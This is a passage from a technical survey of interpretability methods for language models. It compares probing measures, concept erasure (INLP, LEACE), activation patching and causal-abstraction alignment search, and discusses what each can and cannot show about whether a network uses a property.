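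To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the probes by each criterion. The rankings were similar in some broad ways. Both criteria favoured a small weight decay and usually smaller probes, and both penalised stopping training very early.

Zhu and Rudzicz report that the criteria "highly agree", although the rank correlations between them are weak. They defend this by noting that accuracy and cross-entropy correlate about as weakly for a single type of control, but that is a low standard for agreement. They also compared selectivity in accuracy with the gain in cross-entropy, although their derivation requires cross-entropy for both. They don't report the correlation when both use cross-entropy, so the experiment does not directly test the theory.

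The equivalence doesn't extend to comparing representations. If two layers share a control vector, such as the word embedding, the same number is subtracted from both, so the gain always ranks them by their ordinary cross-entropy. A control task gives each layer its own control score, which can change the order. On ELMo, baselined V-information, which is a gain of the first kind, is higher for layer 1, while selectivity is higher for layer 2.

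Zhu and Rudzicz sensibly advise using a control instead of relying on a probe's loss alone, but the choice of control still matters.

### Matching the measure to the question

Conditional gain and share of headroom can conflict too, as they did when Garg shifted the data for the meta-analysis networks.

Most of these conflicts disappear once the experimenter chooses a question. For each question, the table lists a suitable measure, the choices to make before looking at results, and a mistake that is still possible.

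| Research question | Measure | What to fix in advance | Mistake still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does a probe predict the property on new data? | Held-out accuracy or R² | Probe family, training data, how to split it | Crediting the network with a shortcut in the data or labels the probe memorised |
| Could the probe have succeeded by memorising labels for words? | Selectivity, reported with both accuracies | Control task, probe family, dataset size | Preferring a layer because it has lost word identity |
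| Has the representation lost information that no reader could recover? | Mutual information, preferably worked out from how the network computes the representation | Property, distribution of inputs | Treating one probe's lower bound as the true amount |
| How much can a particular kind of reader extract? | V-information | Probe family, distribution of inputs | Concluding that a property is absent when the family was wrong |
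| What does the representation add to something simpler? | Conditional V-information | Baseline, probe family | Blaming the representation when there was little left to add |
| How much of the possible improvement does it provide? | Share of headroom | Simple inputs for the floor, full input for the ceiling, predictors for both | Overstating the share because the floor or ceiling is too low |
| How easily can a probe learn the property from this dataset? | Online or variational code | Dataset size, plus the training procedure and blocks (online) or the prior (variational) | Assuming the same layer would win with more data |
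| How many examples does a probe need to do well enough? | ε sample complexity | Target loss, training procedure | Assuming the ranking holds for a stricter target |
| How much does the representation help after a given number of examples? | Bayesian mutual information | Prior, number of examples | Calling a representation uninformative because the prior was poor |

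## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Accuracy, mutual information, V-information and description length all compare a representation with labels. They do not depend on the layers after it, so two networks with identical representations but different later layers would get identical scores. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. Suppose someone adds a neuron with no outgoing connections to a middle layer of a language model, and its value is negative when the subject of a sentence is masculine and positive when the subject is feminine. A linear probe on that layer can now predict the subject's gender perfectly, but the model's output is unchanged.

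### Properties that training had no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether trained networks also carry information they don't need. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, using pairs from MultiNLI, a collection similar to SNLI. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of its 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. They made two similar sets, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

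They trained sentence encoders on each restricted set and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used MLP probes to predict the property from the encoders' vectors for other sentences, in which the property did vary. The table gives probe accuracy for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Encoder trained on ordinary pairs | Encoder trained on pairs where the property never varies |
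|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The largest fall across four types of encoder was 2.6 points. The probes could not have memorised the words that reveal each property, because those words did not appear in both their training and test data.

Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the encoders started with random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors, the restricted and ordinary training sets gave similar results (63.1% and 63.8%).

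The restricted sets were not perfectly uniform, since the rule for selecting pairs agreed with the probing data's own labels only 88% to 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained networks to decide whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probes did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, even though those networks performed the task equally well, so larger networks may keep irrelevant details simply because they have room for them.

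### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, removing that property should make its output worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. Their method of removal, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. It then deletes the directions that the classifier's weights use. For a single direction w of length 1, the deletion is

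h′ = h − (w · h)w

INLP trains a classifier, deletes the directions it uses from the vectors, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier does almost no better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers then passed the edited vectors to BERT's final step, which predicts words.

Deleting almost anything can do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and it originally predicted 94% of words correctly. (This is an easy test, because BERT could see the words it had to predict.)

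| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after INLP | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
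| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Deleting the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for deleting random directions. There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that grammatical relations are also important, because INLP had to delete nearly the whole vector, and random deletion on that scale did almost as much damage.

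"Amnesic Probing" reports no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the harm from removing it. With only six properties, a rank correlation would need to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the missing correlation.

Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict hidden words, as it does in training. It got 57.0% right, but only 33.3% after they removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from its representations. The removal mostly harmed predictions of grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of".

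### Deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found. If the network then does worse, they conclude that it needed the property; otherwise, they conclude that it didn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* tested whether this deletion removes the property. Small networks read a sequence and tracked one of three things: whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity), how a series of moves had rearranged three objects, or how deeply brackets were nested. The tests covered five architectures, including transformers and LSTMs, with four training runs for each task.

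After the probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the same layer came within 0.02 of the old one's accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. The deletion reduced some networks' accuracy on brackets by close to a third and accuracy on the other two tasks by at most 4.9%, but a new probe could still find the property in both cases.

A representation with two copies of a property y shows how this can happen:

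h = (y, y)

Suppose a representation stores the same number twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second copy. The deletion will make the network fail if its later layers read only the first copy, but will have no effect if they read only the second, even though the network depends on y in both cases.

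The study therefore used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 directions. On parity and rearrangements, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The paper concludes that the networks needed the information, but most runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. In the LSTMs trained on parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate on average after the deletions, although the networks had lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy. By the paper's argument, that result can't show that the networks needed the property, because it was still there.

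The evidence is better for Mamba-2, another architecture. The new probe predicted parity with 52% accuracy, close to chance, and the networks lost 97% of their above-chance accuracy. But in one run of the original Mamba, the new probe was also close to chance and the network still solved the task. The network presumably kept the parity in a form that linear probes can't read.

Probes can also be misleading about where a network uses a property. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on brackets, the best probe was at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most harm at layer 7. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found a similar mismatch for groups of neurons in four image classifiers. Probes did best on neurons that responded much more, or much less, to one class of image than to others, but deletion did the most harm when the neurons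 both favoured the class and were highly active overall.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

INLP can delete too much as well as too little. According to *LEACE* (2023), Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that it damages useful parts of the representation that are unrelated to the property. Applying INLP at several layers of a transformer does enough damage to turn the model's output into gibberish.

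LEACE, the method that the 2023 paper introduced, deletes much less. It is based on a theorem that if the average representation is the same for every label, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on the examples with a given label is at least its loss on their average representation. If all the labels share the same average, the probe therefore does no better than always outputting its prediction for that average. The converse holds for cross-entropy, because if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to a constant predictor lowers its loss.

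In the two-copy example, with y equal to 0 or 1, the averages for the two labels differ by (1, 1). Deleting the first number leaves a difference of (0, 1), which a new probe can find. Deleting the direction (1, 1) removes the difference entirely. In general, for two labels whose averages differ by δ, the LEACE formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations (assumed here to have an inverse). Applying the formula to both averages changes their difference from δ to δ − δ = 0. Of all the linear maps (plus a constant) that make the averages equal, this one changes the representations least, as measured by mean squared distance. With k labels, it deletes at most k − 1 directions.

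When the paper repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE deleted 17 directions, while INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech, since erasing it did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

The paper then erased linear information about part of speech before every layer of several larger language models. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older method that removes the same information less precisely, raised the loss to 3.24. Much of SAL's effect was therefore probably damage unrelated to part of speech.

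LEACE probably does some unrelated damage too. It raised the loss of Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than the frequency model.

Equal group averages don't guarantee that a property is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of another. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while three quarters of group B score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a random member of B outranks a random member of A 75% of the time.

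Nonlinear readers can recover far more. In the earlier example where x is labelled "extreme" or "ordinary", x averages 0 under both labels, so LEACE would leave x unchanged and the next layer could still recover the label. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is infeasible unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data were produced. Erasers designed to block one type of nonlinear reader have failed against others.

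Later layers can also restore what an experimenter has removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. So if a network performs just as well after a linear erasure, it may have recovered the property.

### Patching in another run

*Activation patching* replaces information instead of deleting it. An experimenter runs a model on two inputs that should lead to different outputs, saves a representation from the first run, and inserts it at the same layer and position in the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first input, the inserted representation carried information that the model uses.

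In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probing and patching on rhyming couplets. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write a second line ending in "night". They wanted to know whether models choose a rhyme before starting the second line, and whether they store that choice at the newline token between the lines.

They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, probes on the newline token were clearly more accurate than probes on the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. From the probes alone, one could reasonably conclude that all three of the largest models plan their rhymes at the newline.

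Patching gave a different result. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the newline's representation at layer 33 with the newline's representation from a couplet with a different rhyme made the second line follow the new rhyme 63% of the time. The same replacement had almost no effect at any layer of Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Those models changed their rhyme only when the researchers patched the last word of the first line, which worked at every layer. In Gemma, patching that word worked in the early layers but became much less effective around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work.

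Ma and Rui traced Gemma's switch to five attention heads that copy information from the rhyme word to the newline. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time. The three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost no effect without the other two.

The result for Gemma is fairly strong evidence of use, although it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% is 48% to 78%. The negative results are harder to interpret, because a model that uses both the newline and the original rhyme word might keep its rhyme when only one of them changes. Patching the newline while blocking later access to the rhyme word would test for this.

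Patching and deletion can also give different results on the same representation. In a pretrained Mamba model that *Refit the Probe* fine-tuned on parity, patching one late layer recovered 97.5% of the difference between two inputs' output scores, but deleting a single probe direction there had no clear effect. The layer held enough information to determine the answer, but that information didn't depend on any one direction.

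### The same problem in causal tests

Patching a whole vector transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. To test a single property, an experimenter has to decide which part of the vector to swap. *Distributed alignment search*, a common method in causal abstraction, learns this from examples:

1. An invertible map φ converts the representations of two inputs into new coordinates.
2. The experimenter replaces some of the first input's coordinates with the second input's.
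3. The inverse of φ converts the result back into a representation, and the network continues from there.

Training adjusts the map φ until the network's output matches what a proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap. Like a probe, the map is trained on examples, and the experimenter has to choose which maps to allow.

Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map φ can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Besides injectivity, the proof assumes that every possible output can be produced by some representation at each layer. The map can then act as a lookup table, turning each swapped set of coordinates into a representation that produces the required output.

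They also trained such maps on Pythia models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a flexible nonlinear map, the 410-million-parameter model matched this algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although it only began to solve the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, the match followed the model's actual performance much more closely.

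This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The researchers recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the property is stored linearly. Otherwise, experimenters have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they say probing research never solved.

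Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the general approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They relate the problem to an old philosophical objection that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, far too many physical systems implement far too many computations. They accept that mappings need limits and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question. The experiment with names supports this, because the nonlinear map failed on test sentences with names absent from its training data. Requiring it to work on new names would therefore have exposed the false match.

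Restricting φ to linear maps does not solve the problem completely, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues show with their unconnected gender neuron. Let g be that neuron's value, and let n be the value along a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). Suppose "man" has g = −2, "woman" has g = 2, and both have n = −1. A 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2. If an experimenter swaps the first coordinate from "woman" into the run for "man" and rotates back, the new value of n is

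−1 + (2 − (−2))/2 = 1

The model now writes "are" instead of "is", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number. Linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations produced similar false matches in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which an intervention works through a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses directions the model normally ignores. In the gender example, though, the match is clearly false. One could check this by changing g alone, which has no effect on the verb, and by comparing n for "man" and "woman" in ordinary sentences, where it is the same.
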